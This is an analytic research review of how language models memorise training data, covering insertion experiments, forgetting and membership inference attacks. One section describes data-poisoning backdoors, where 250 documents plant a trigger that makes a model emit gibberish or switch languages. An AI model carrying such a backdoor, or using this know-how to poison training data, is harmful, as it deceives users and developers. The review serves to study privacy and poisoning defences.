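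| Parameters | Training tokens | Copies per billion tokens, at 4 copies | Gain from 4 copies | Gain from 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 1.6 | 5.9 points | 14.7 points |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 0.57 | 11.0 points | 25.2 points |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 0.26 | 15.6 points | 32.1 points |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 0.13 | 15.6 points | 30.3 points |

The relative frequency of a question falls about thirteenfold from the top row to the bottom, yet the gain more than doubles. A figure for copies per billion tokens is therefore of little use without the model's size.

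Depth seems to matter much less. Wei and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter model with 32 layers memorised slightly more than the usual 16-layer one, and a model with 8 layers slightly less. These small differences could be due to chance. The deeper models are also narrower, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of width.

### Copies early and late in training

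Six more one-billion-parameter models were trained on 100 billion tokens, with all the insertions confined to one half or one quarter of the run. The model trained on the inserted texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of the run. The model trained on them only in the last quarter had memorised more than the ordinary perturbed model, whose copies were spread over the whole run.

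These models were trained on the same number of copies in a corpus of the same size, so the relative frequency was identical, but the results were opposite. Relative frequency therefore can't be the whole explanation, even for a single model size.

Wei and colleagues also measured memorisation at checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps in the four quarter-length runs, using Wikipedia passages and paraphrase pairs with 256 copies. Memorisation rose while the insertions continued, peaked when they stopped, and declined during the remaining training. Testing a model only at the end of training may therefore miss texts that it could have reproduced earlier.

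Confining the copies to a quarter of training also packs them more tightly. A text with 256 copies appears about every 47 steps instead of every 188, so comparing the last quarter with even spacing changes both the timing and the density of the copies. Comparing the four quarters with each other avoids this problem, because the density is the same in each. The learning rate still differs between quarters. Its average in the last quarter is about a sixth of that in the first, which should make late copies less effective, but they still left the strongest trace.

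Bordt and colleagues reached a different result when they grouped test questions by the average position of their copies in training. As expected, questions with an early average showed the least contamination. But questions with an average near the middle showed more contamination than those with a late average. Bordt and colleagues suggest that spacing copies throughout training helps a model remember them.

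This result could also come from differences in the number of copies. The analysis combined questions with different numbers of copies to gain statistical power, and the average position of 144 random copies is nearly always close to the middle of training, while the average of 4 copies varies widely. If the combined data were not adjusted for this, the middle group would contain more of the highly repeated questions. Hubble's timing runs avoid the problem because the experimenters chose when the copies appeared. They are better evidence about the effect of placing every copy late, but they don't show whether spacing helps if the last copy appears at the same point in training.

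### How forgetting works

To study forgetting, Bordt and colleagues inserted questions into the training data of a 124-million-parameter model between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training. After another 2.5 billion tokens of ordinary text, the model still did better on all the inserted questions than on held-out ones. After 12.5 billion, the advantage in accuracy had disappeared, even for questions inserted 144 times.

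When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of on new text, the difference in loss between inserted and held-out questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. This may explain why some earlier studies, which trained models several times on a fixed dataset, found that the models never completely forgot.

Bordt and colleagues also found forgetting in a larger model. They took a partly trained version of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo and inserted four test sets into its training data, with 4 copies of each question. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. A one-billion-parameter version forgot along almost the same curve once they scaled the number of tokens by the ratio of the models' sizes (5.9). This suggests that larger models need proportionally more new text to forget.

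One contributor to forgetting is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every step. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, the share of an update from step $t_1$ that directly survives at step $t_2$ is

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

Hubble uses a decay strength of 0.1. If its training software applies decay in this way, an update made a quarter of the way through training keeps about 53% of its direct weight at the end of the 100-billion-token run, but only about 5% at the end of the 500-billion-token run. This difference may explain part of the apparent dilution.

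But weight decay can't fully explain why the smaller run forgot the texts from its first quarter, since updates from that quarter kept about 35% to 53% of their direct weight. Later updates must have cancelled much of what remained. Bordt and colleagues also found that forgetting was always faster than the formula implies and that it happened even without weight decay, though stronger decay sped it up considerably.

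They also applied the formula to published training settings, and it implies that almost nothing survives directly from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training or the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's. They infer that these models have probably forgotten their earliest data. This is a plausible estimate rather than a measurement, because early text also influences everything the model learns afterwards.

### Contaminated test questions in a longer run

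Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the contamination experiment in their 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on 210 billion tokens. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. In the earlier model of nearly the same size, trained on 32 billion tokens, the gains were 16 and 43 points. A few copies of a test question therefore raise accuracy far less in a model that trains for much longer.

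The longer run's 144 copies in 210 billion tokens come to 0.69 per billion, the same relative frequency as 22 copies in 32 billion. The earlier model gained 30 points from 12 copies, so the longer run should have gained more if relative frequency determined the effect, but it gained only 19. The effect therefore fell by more than relative frequency predicts, whereas in the smallest model it fell by less. The experiments used different architectures, base corpora and question formats, so neither discrepancy gives a precise correction, but relative frequency looks like a rough guide at best.

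Bordt and Pawelczyk also inserted a separate group of questions early in the run. After the model had trained on five times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, the effect was still significant for questions with 144 copies. The earlier small model had lost its advantage after the same multiple. Heavy repetition may therefore have a lasting effect in some models.

The effect was also significant for questions with 4 copies, but not for those with intermediate numbers of copies. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect this is because the groups of questions differed in difficulty. With 90% confidence intervals, about one group in ten would also appear significant by chance.

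### Why a fixed number of poisoned documents can work

Research on data poisoning seems to contradict dilution. A poisoner adds malicious documents to the training data, often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaves normally.

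Souly and colleagues found that the attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. They trained each configuration three times with different random seeds, so the result doesn't depend on a single run. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, 250 documents come to roughly 21 per billion tokens for the smallest model and 1 per billion for the largest. This twentyfold drop in relative frequency made little difference.

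Differences in model size explain most of the apparent conflict. The poisoned models grew along with their corpora, whereas Hubble's comparison enlarges only the corpus. Larger models learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues suggest that greater model size may offset the effect of more clean data. Bordt and colleagues found the same pattern with test questions, where the gain from 4 copies did not fall as models and corpora grew together at 20 tokens per parameter.

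This is only a partial explanation. Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and double the usual number of tokens, and the attack worked about equally well. Corpus size therefore varied fourfold for each model, close to the fivefold change in Hubble.

The difference may lie in what the model has to learn. All 250 poisoned documents teach one simple rule, that gibberish follows the trigger, and the model doesn't need to reproduce any of them. A biography teaches details that apply to one person. The number of exposures matters too. Hubble's closest level to 250 is 256 copies, where many tests are near their maximum in both corpora and so can't show much dilution. If an attack succeeds easily, a moderate weakening could go undetected for the same reason.

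Backdoors can also fade. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they continued training it on clean text, the attack's success rate slowly declined, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned documents into the data. The findings can all hold if the effect of dilution varies with the model, the task and the number of exposures, but not if relative frequency always determines what a model learns.

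### Diluting and ordering sensitive data

Wei and colleagues present dilution as a best practice for reducing memorisation and advise developers to place sensitive data early in training. Both measures would probably help in the conditions the researchers tested, but each has practical limits.

Dilution works only if the added data doesn't bring more copies of the sensitive text. Hubble kept the number of copies fixed, but a developer who collects five times as many web pages may also collect five times as many copies of a popular news article. 16 copies would then become 80, and the relative frequency would stay the same. Longer training is also expensive, and a developer who can afford it may choose a larger model, which memorises more. Removing duplicates is more direct and could cut 16 copies to 1 without extra training. Wei and colleagues recommend dilution in addition to removing duplicates,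 not instead of it.

Placing sensitive texts early in training requires the developer to know which texts are sensitive. A developer who has identified a list of home addresses can delete it, which is safer than relying on the model to forget it. Early placement makes more sense for material that is useful to train on but shouldn't be reproduced, such as copyrighted books. The timing runs don't show how much of the benefit of training on such material remains after the model forgets its wording.

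The evidence for ordering also comes from one-billion-parameter models, which had 75 billion tokens of training left after the first quarter in which to forget. If forgetting scales with model size as it did in OLMo, Hubble's eight-billion-parameter model would need about 520 billion tokens, more than its longest training run. Bordt and colleagues also warn that their results on test questions may not apply to random strings or other uniquely identifying information, the kind of text that matters most for privacy.

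Placing sensitive texts early in training does not protect them in models released partway through. Wei and colleagues published 243 checkpoints for each model trained on 500 billion tokens. If a developer put sensitive texts in the first quarter of such a run and published the checkpoints, anyone could download a checkpoint saved when memorisation was strongest.

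## Scoring membership inference attacks against known members

Experimenters can also use a record of which texts a model trained on, and how often, to grade membership inference attacks. The attack scores every text without access to the record, and the experimenters then check how well the scores separate inserted texts from held-out ones. Wei and colleagues graded four attacks this way and call the resulting benchmark HubbleMIA. All four take little compute, because they need only the model's probabilities for the text and no further training.

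### Four attacks on one sentence

The loss attack uses a low average loss $L(x)$ as a sign of membership, so it can wrongly flag text that the model never trained on but that is easy to predict. The other three attacks are designed to correct for this.

The zlib attack divides the loss by $b(x)$, the size of the text in bytes after compression with the standard program zlib:

$$\text{zlib}(x) = \frac{L(x)}{b(x)}$$

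A repetitive text, such as a song's refrain, compresses to a small size, and language models also predict it easily. Dividing the loss by this small size raises the ratio, so the refrain looks less like a member than it would from its loss alone.

Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in the text. If $M_k$ is the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

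$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|M_k|}\sum_{i \in M_k} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A high score is a sign of membership.

Min-K%++ first adjusts each token's log-probability for how predictable that position was:

$$s_i = \frac{\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The attack averages the lowest $k$% of these adjusted scores. A probability of 0.1 is evidence against membership if another token had a much higher probability, but evidence for it if no other token had a higher one. This attack needs the model's full list of probabilities at each position, whereas the others need only the probability of the true token.

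This example uses the sentence "Call me at nine", with each word as one token and the same four probabilities as in the first worked example of loss.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Other possible tokens | Adjusted score $s_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.5 | −0.69 | five at 0.1 each | 1.00 |
| me | 0.25 | −1.39 | one at 0.75 | −1.73 |
| at | 0.8 | −0.22 | four at 0.05 each | 0.50 |
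| nine | 0.1 | −2.30 | eighteen at 0.05 each | 3.00 |

For "me", the mean log-probability is 0.25 × (−1.39) + 0.75 × (−0.29), or −0.56, and the standard deviation is 0.48. The token's own log-probability is 0.83 below the mean, and dividing −0.83 by the standard deviation gives −1.73.

The loss is 1.15. The sentence compresses to 23 bytes (more than its 15 characters, because the format adds a few bytes), so the zlib ratio is 0.050. With $k$ at 50%, Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of "me" and "nine" and gives −1.84. Min-K%++ averages the adjusted scores of "me" and "at" and gives −0.62. It leaves out "nine", the least likely word in the sentence, because "nine" was still the model's top prediction for that position.

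Suppose that training on a few copies raises the four probabilities to 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and training on many copies raises them all to 0.99. In both cases, less likely tokens share the remaining probability equally.

| Copies in training | Loss | zlib ratio | Min-K% | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 0.050 | −1.84 | −0.62 |
| A few | 0.48 | 0.021 | −0.80 | 0.42 |
| Many | 0.01 | 0.0004 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

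As the model memorises a text, the first three scores keep moving in the direction of membership, but the Min-K%++ score rises and then falls. When the true token is the model's best guess, with probability $p$, and the other tokens share the remaining probability equally, the true token's adjusted score is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1. A completely memorised sentence can therefore score lower than a partly memorised one.

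### Held-out texts and a placebo

HubbleMIA uses three sets of inserted texts: passages from unpopular Gutenberg books, fictional biographies and MMLU questions. In each set, the texts at level 0 are the non-members, and the texts at each other level are compared with them separately as the members. Wei and colleagues ran the attacks on the perturbed models with one and eight billion parameters, both trained on 500 billion tokens.

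The experimenters also ran the attacks on a standard model, which trained on neither the members nor the non-members. Every attack on this model should therefore have an AUC of about 0.5, and any departure must come from luck or from a fault in how the experimenters assigned the texts to the two groups. A blind baseline looks for such faults by training a separate classifier on the wording. Testing the standard model is a more direct check, because it uses the same attacks on the same texts.

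The standard model's AUCs range from 0.450 to 0.545. Most of the spread comes from the levels with few texts. For $m$ members and $n$ non-members, an AUC that is truly 0.5 has a standard error of about

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{12}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}\right)}$$

The table applies this to the approximate size of each level, with 2,800 non-members.

| Copies | Members per set | Standard error | Placebo AUCs, all sets and attacks |
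|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.479–0.522 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.480–0.505 |
| 16 | 500 | 0.014 | 0.474–0.523 |
| 64 | 200 | 0.021 | 0.458–0.540 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.029 | 0.450–0.545 |

All 60 placebo results are within about two standard errors of 0.5, as expected if the random assignment worked. An AUC of 0.54 could easily occur by chance at 64 or 256 copies, but would be surprising at 1 or 4.

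### Results by number of copies

The next table gives the AUCs for the perturbed models, with the loss attack's placebo result for the same texts. It leaves out Min-K%, whose AUC is within 0.003 of the loss attack's in every case.

| Texts | Model and attack | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 8 billion, loss | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
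| Passages | 8 billion, zlib | 0.530 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Passages | 8 billion, Min-K%++ | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.949 |
| Passages | 1 billion, loss | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| Passages | Placebo, loss | 0.522 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.540 | 0.545 |
| Biographies | 8 billion, loss | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Biographies | 8 billion, zlib | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
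| Biographies | 8 billion, Min-K%++ | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.892 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| Biographies | 1 billion, loss | 0.506 | 0.557 | 0.696 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| Biographies | Placebo, loss | 0.489 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.486 | 0.516 |
| MMLU | 8 billion, loss | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MMLU | 8 billion, zlib | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.775 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| MMLU | 8 billion, Min-K%++ | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.986 |
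| MMLU | 1 billion, loss | 0.499 | 0.524 | 0.575 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| MMLU | Placebo, loss | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.512 | 0.459 | 0.476 |

On the larger model, the loss attack is close to chance at 1 copy, clearly useful at 16 and almost perfect at 64. On the smaller model, the attack needs roughly four times as many copies to perform similarly. For passages, its AUC is 0.730 on the smaller model at 64 copies and 0.732 on the larger model at 16.

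Wei and colleagues describe the results at 1 copy as near-random. That fairly describes how well the attacks work on a single text, but the larger model seems to retain a faint trace. Min-K%++ has an AUC of 0.571 on biographies and 0.580 on MMLU questions, at least six standard errors above 0.5, and its placebo results on the same texts are 0.500 and 0.510.

For small effects, the placebo result for the same texts is a better guide than the overall range. The passages randomly assigned 1 copy happen to be slightly easier than the held-out ones (placebo AUC 0.522), and those assigned 4 copies happen to be slightly harder (0.486). The loss attack's AUC on the larger model rises only from 0.539 at 1 copy to 0.556 at 4, but its gain over the placebo rises from 0.017 to 0.070.

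The smaller model's AUC of 0.520 for passages with 1 copy is nearly two standard errors above chance. The same comparison shows that this is not evidence that the attack detects membership, because the standard model, which trained on none of the passages, scores 0.522.

### Differences between the attacks

Min-K%++ is the best attack on all three sets at 4 copies and on two of them at 16 copies. On the third set, biographies, it trails the loss attack by 0.005, a difference too small to be meaningful.

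Min-K%++ falls behind at 256 copies. On the larger model, its AUC drops between 64 and 256 copies on every set, with the largest drop on passages, from 0.987 to 0.949. Wei and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The cause is probably the effect in the worked example, where the score fell once the model became nearly certain of every token. The smaller model has memorised the texts less completely, and its Min-K%++ AUCs are still rising at 256 copies, which fits this explanation. Another possible cause is that the adjustment divides by $\sigma_i$, which is tiny when the model is nearly certain. If the model gives 99% to the wrong token and 1% to the true one, the adjusted score is about −10, and one such token could outweigh dozens of memorised ones.

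The close match between Min-K% and loss is also odd. On passages, their AUCs agree to three decimal places in 17 of the 18 published comparisons. Some similarity is natural because unlikely tokens contribute most of the loss. In "Call me at nine", two of the four words account for 80% of it. But two attacks using substantially different tokens would probably rank at least some texts differently. With $k$ at 100%, Min-K% uses every token and becomes the loss attack with the sign reversed. Wei and colleagues used ready-made attacks from the OpenUnlearning software library and don't report the value of $k$. Anyone who builds on these results should check that value first. Until then, it is safer to count Min-K% and loss as one attack than as two that agree.

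Zlib is slightly worse than loss on passages and biographies, and much worse on MMLU questions, where its AUC at 16 copies is 0.775, against 0.857 for loss. Text length probably explains this. The loss is an average, so it doesn't grow with length, but the compressed size does. A long question therefore has a low ratio of loss to compressed size and looks like a member even if it isn't one. Length matters less for the passages, which are all 1,000 characters long, and the biographies, which follow one template. Because the experimenters assigned the questions at random, length doesn't favour members or non-members, but it adds noise that hides part of the effect of training.

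In *OLMo-Detect*, by contrast, zlib was the best of 15 attacks. The members and non-members came from matched natural sources, so zlib's advantage may depend on the kind of text or on differences between the groups that the matching did not remove.

### How pooling changes the score

Wei and colleagues also report a pooled AUC, which treats every inserted text as a member, however many copies of it were inserted. For the loss attack on passages, the pooled AUC is 0.629 on the larger model. This figure depends on how many texts were inserted at each number of copies, as well as on the attack.

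Because AUC counts correctly ranked pairs and the non-members are the same at every level, the pooled AUC is the average of the separate AUCs, weighted by the number of members $n_d$ at each level $d$:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_d n_d \, \text{AUC}_d}{\sum_d n_d}$$

For passages, Hubble's ratio of 10:10:5:2:1 from the lowest copy level to the highest gives

$$\frac{10(0.539) + 10(0.556) + 5(0.732) + 2(0.996) + 1(1.000)}{28} = 0.629$$

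which matches the published figure. The same weights reproduce the pooled loss results for biographies (0.692) and MMLU questions (0.673). The match also settles an ambiguity in the paper, whose description of the set-up defines members as texts with more than one copy. Leaving out the texts with exactly one copy would have raised the pooled figure for passages to 0.678, so the published score must include them.

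With other mixes, the same attack on the same model would look much weaker or much stronger.

| Mix of passages at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 copies | Pooled AUC of the loss attack |
|---|---|
| All at 1 copy | 0.539 |
| 10:10:5:2:1, as in Hubble | 0.629 |
| Equal numbers at every level | 0.765 |
| 1:2:5:10:10 | 0.903 |

Pooled scores are still useful for comparing attacks on the same texts, although the winner depends on the mix of copy counts. Min-K%++ has the highest pooled AUC on all three sets because most of Hubble's inserted texts have few copies. With the last mix in the table, loss would beat it on passages, 0.903 to 0.900. Comparing two benchmarks with different mixes is of little use unless the comparison is made separately at each copy count.

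### What AUC implies about false accusations

Hubble's tables give only AUC, and a given AUC is compatible with many true positive rates at a low false positive rate.

At the highest copy levels, however, AUC sets a useful minimum. Any member that an attack misses at a false positive rate of 1% ranks below at least 1% of the non-members, and so loses at least 1% of its pairs. It follows that

$$\text{TPR at 1\%} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1 - \text{AUC}}{0.01}$$

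At a 1% false positive rate, an attack with an AUC printed as 1.000 must catch at least 95% of members, because the unrounded AUC is at least 0.9995. An AUC printed as 0.996 guarantees only about 55%. An AUC below 0.99 guarantees no minimum, so estimating the share caught requires an assumption about the shape of the scores. If member and non-member scores follow bell curves of equal width, the loss attack would catch about 30% of biographies with 16 copies, 7% of passages with 16 copies and 1.4% of passages with 1 copy at this false positive rate, compared with 1% for random guessing.

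The bell-curve estimate works badly for pooled scores. It predicts from the pooled AUC of 0.629 that the attack catches about 3% of all inserted passages. But passages with 64 or 256 copies make up 3 in every 28, and the minimum detection rates for those two levels alone imply that the attack catches at least 7% overall. The pooled AUC averages over a small group of heavily repeated texts, on which the attack is very reliable, and the rest, on which it is weak.

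Anyone can download the models and texts and calculate the true positive rates directly. With about 2,800 non-members per set, a false positive rate of 1% means about 28 wrongly flagged texts, enough for a fair estimate. A rate of 0.01% would mean less than one text, so these sets can't measure it.

### Natural copy counts instead of inserted ones

When a training corpus is public, researchers can count how often a sentence occurs in it without inserting anything. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) counted how often sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six well-known novels occur in the training data of OLMo 2 and Pythia. The non-members were mostly the same sentences with one word changed, and a search confirmed that the changed versions did not occur in the data.

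On the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999, so more copies did not improve detection across these ranges. The AUC reached 0.83 only for a set of famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies. That figure is based on 12 members and 10 non-members, and its 95% interval is 0.65 to 0.98.

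In Hubble, by contrast, 64 copies are enough for a clear signal even in the smaller model. Dilution explains part of the difference. The OLMo 2 model trained on about four trillion tokens, eight times as many as Hubble's, so 128 copies there have the same relative frequency as 16 in Hubble, where the smaller model's AUC for passages is only 0.55. The sentences are also much shorter than Hubble's passages, so an attack has fewer tokens to work with. The non-members share nearly all their wording with members, so training on a member probably lowers the loss on its altered version too.

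The lack of random assignment matters at least as much. A sentence with 500 copies also differs from one with 5 because it comes from a different book or is quoted more often. The altered sentences cause a similar problem. In over 90% of pairs, the model had a lower loss on the original than on the altered sentence, and the gap was about the same whether the original had one copy or a hundred. Nik Khah concludes that the gap reflects the original author's better choice of word, not memory. Hubble's paraphrase pairs avoid this problem because either sentence in a pair could have been the one inserted.

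Nik Khah then tried to control for differences between sentences by running each one through an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model and checking whether the model that had seen it more often had the lower loss. Among sentences from the same book, the correlation was −0.08 for models of about seven billion parameters. Memorisation would produce a negative correlation, but this one accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Between books, the correlation was −0.94. This could reflect strong memorisation, but OLMo 2 and Pythia also differ in how well they predict each author's style in general, and six books are too few to separate the two explanations. Hubble's standard and perturbed models allow a much cleaner comparison because they share an architecture and nearly all their training data.

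### Attacks that use other models

All four Hubble attacks judge a text by the target model alone, so they have to guess how hard the text would be for a model that had not trained on it. Stronger attacks measure this with other models. The best known is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, describe and extend. It has four steps:

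1. Train many "shadow models" that imitate the target, some with the text in their training data and some without it.
2. Record each shadow model's score for the text, such as its loss.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the text and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. Divide the height of the first curve at the target model's score $s$ by the height of the second.

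$$\text{LiRA}(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Suppose the shadow models have an average loss of 1.05 on a text if they trained on it and 1.15 if they did not, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both cases. If the target model's loss on the text is 1.02, the likelihood ratio is about 2.2, which is mild evidence of membership. A stock legal notice might have a loss of 0.30 on every shadow model, with or without training, so its ratio would be about 1. The loss attack would rank the notice far above the first text, but LiRA would rank it below.

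Rossi and colleagues argue that a single loss per text discards useful information, because the losses on neighbouring tokens are related. They instead use the full list of token losses and estimate how these vary together across the shadow models. A text of 128 tokens requires 8,256 variances and covariances, too many to estimate reliably from a handful of shadow models. They blend the estimates with a simpler pattern in which the token losses are unrelated, and use the same covariances for models trained with and without the text. In one of their tests, at a false positive rate of 0.01%, the new version identified up to 87.5 times as many members as the ordinary one. For their language experiments, they trained a small network from scratch and fine-tuned a larger model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to pretraining.

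Running LiRA on Hubble's largest perturbed model with sixteen shadow models would take about 600,000 hours of processor time, three times as much as the whole project took. Hubble's existing perturbed models can't serve as the shadow models because they all use the same assignment of copies. A held-out text is absent from every one of them, so LiRA can't fit its "in" curve. Researchers who plan to use shadow models usually draw a new random subset of the test texts for each training run, so that every text is in the training data of some models and not others.

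Using a single reference model takes much less compute. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, subtract the fine-tuned model's loss on each token from the model's loss before fine-tuning. The average differences were close, at 0.393 for 10,000 members and 0.331 for 10,000 non-members. The largest differences did not help tell the groups apart, because they came from technical terms that fine-tuning had made more likely in both.

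A few extreme tokens can dominate the average loss difference. Suppose the differences for a six-token member are 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and those for a non-member are −0.1, 0, 5.0, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.2. The non-member has the higher average, 0.73 against 0.13, because of one technical term with a difference of 5.0. Chen and colleagues instead slide a short window along the text and count the windows in which the fine-tuned model has the lower loss. With two-token windows, it has the lower loss in all five of the member's windows but only two of the non-member's five. The full attack combines several window lengths.

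Across eleven datasets, this raised the average AUC from 0.754 for the best earlier attack to 0.839. The average share of members detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 5.2% to 14.6%. These results are for fine-tuned models, which train on a small dataset several times and are easier to attack than pretrained ones.

The same calculation is possible on Hubble, with the standard model as the reference for the perturbed one. The standard model would be an unusually good reference because the two models differ in almost nothing but the inserted texts. An author who suspects that a commercial model was trained on a book has no such reference, so the result would be closer to an upper limit on what this kind of attack can detect than to what an outsider could achieve.

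## When inserted texts affect one another

Random assignment makes Hubble's inserted and held-out texts comparable, but a single model trains on all the inserted texts. A model that has trained on thousands of biographies from one template will predict a new biography better. Each text's score therefore depends partly on which other texts the experimenters inserted. This effect, called interference, changes both what a benchmark measures and how precise the measurement is.

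### Three designs for testing an attack

Even and colleagues treat the testing of an attack as a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments. The treatment is the inclusion of a text in the training data, and the outcome is the score that the attack then gives the text. They compare three designs:

- Many runs: for each test text, the experimenters flip a coin to decide whether to add it to a fixed dataset. They then train a new model and record that one text's score.
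- One run: the experimenters flip a coin for every test text, add all the chosen texts to the dataset, train one model and record every score from it. Hubble is a version of this design, with several copy levels instead of a coin.
- No run: the experimenters take a finished model and collect some texts that it probably trained on and others that it cannot have trained on, as in WikiMIA.

The many-run design avoids interference, which occurs when the treatment of one unit affects the outcome of another. In the one-run design, inserting some texts can change the scores of texts that were left out, much as vaccinating some people also protects their unvaccinated neighbours. The no-run design has interference too, and it adds confounding, because the researcher does not assign which texts are members, and members and non-members differ in ways that affect their scores.

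The language-model experiments in the paper concern confounding. To correct for it, a classifier estimates from each text alone the probability $\pi$ that it is a member. Each non-member then gets a weight of $\pi/(1-\pi)$, which makes the non-members as a group resemble the members more closely. A non-member rated 80% likely to be a member gets a weight of 4, and one rated 10% likely gets a weight of 1/9.

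To test the correction, Even and colleagues fine-tuned a small Pythia model on half the titles of the Biden administration's press statements. The loss attack had an AUC above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration. The correction lowered the AUC to about 0.6, close to the AUC when the non-members were the other half of the Biden titles. They also applied the correction to the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, using six of the test sets that Duan and colleagues had filtered for overlap. The correction removed most of the attack's apparent success on arXiv papers, GitHub code and biomedical papers, where the filter had made members and non-members most different.

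The correction works only for differences that the classifier can detect, and only if some non-members resemble members. Few would on WikiMIA, where word counts separate the two groups almost perfectly. None of these experiments tests whether inserted texts affect one another.

### Potential outcomes with a shared model

Causal inference usually gives each text $i$ two potential outcomes: its score $Y_i(1)$ if the model trains on it and its score $Y_i(0)$ if the model does not. Experimenters can observe only one of them, so they estimate the average effect over many texts:

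$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\,]$$

This notation assumes that a text's score depends only on whether that text is in the training data. When all the texts share a model, text $i$'s score depends on which of the $n$ texts are included, and is written $Y_i(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_j$ is 1 if text $j$ is in the training data and 0 if it is not. Suppose there are only two test texts, the biographies of Dora Sloan and Philip Kivikko. The table gives invented losses on Dora's biography.

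| | Philip's biography left out | Philip's biography included |
|---|---|---|
| Dora's biography left out | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Dora's biography included | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Training on Philip's biography lowers the model's loss on Dora's by 0.2 even if hers is not in the training data, because the two share a template. Training on Dora's biography lowers that loss by 0.6 if Philip's is left out and by 0.5 if it is included. If a fair coin decides whether to include Philip's, including Dora's lowers the loss by 0.55 on average.

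The coin flips still remove confounding, because each is independent of the other flips and of the text's difficulty. Even and colleagues prove that the ordinary comparison of members and non-members therefore estimates a causal effect, averaged over the random inclusion of the other texts. But that effect depends on how many other texts there are. Hubble's biography results, for example, measure the effect of adding one biography to a corpus that already contains thousands of similar ones.

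Interference also makes the scores depend on one another. If Philip's coin comes up heads, the losses on all the other biographies fall together. For $n$ scores with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With 1,000 texts and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the mean score is 0.009 if the scores are independent. A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of scores raises it to 0.031, and adding more texts cannot bring it below 0.03. A shift that is the same for members and non-members cancels when the experimenters compare the groups. A shift that mainly affects members does not cancel. Such a shift could arise if inserted texts compete for the model's limited capacity.

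Hubble's placebo test can't detect any of this, because the standard model trained on none of the inserted texts.

### When one run is enough

One run can still give a consistent estimate, meaning one that approaches the true average effect as the number of test texts grows. Even and colleagues prove this for the loss attack if training is stable enough. Swapping one training text for another must change the model's average loss on new texts by at most a small amount $\alpha$, and its loss on any other training text by at most a small amount $\beta$. With losses rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error is then, with high probability, of the order of

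$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \alpha\sqrt{n} + \beta\sqrt{n}$$

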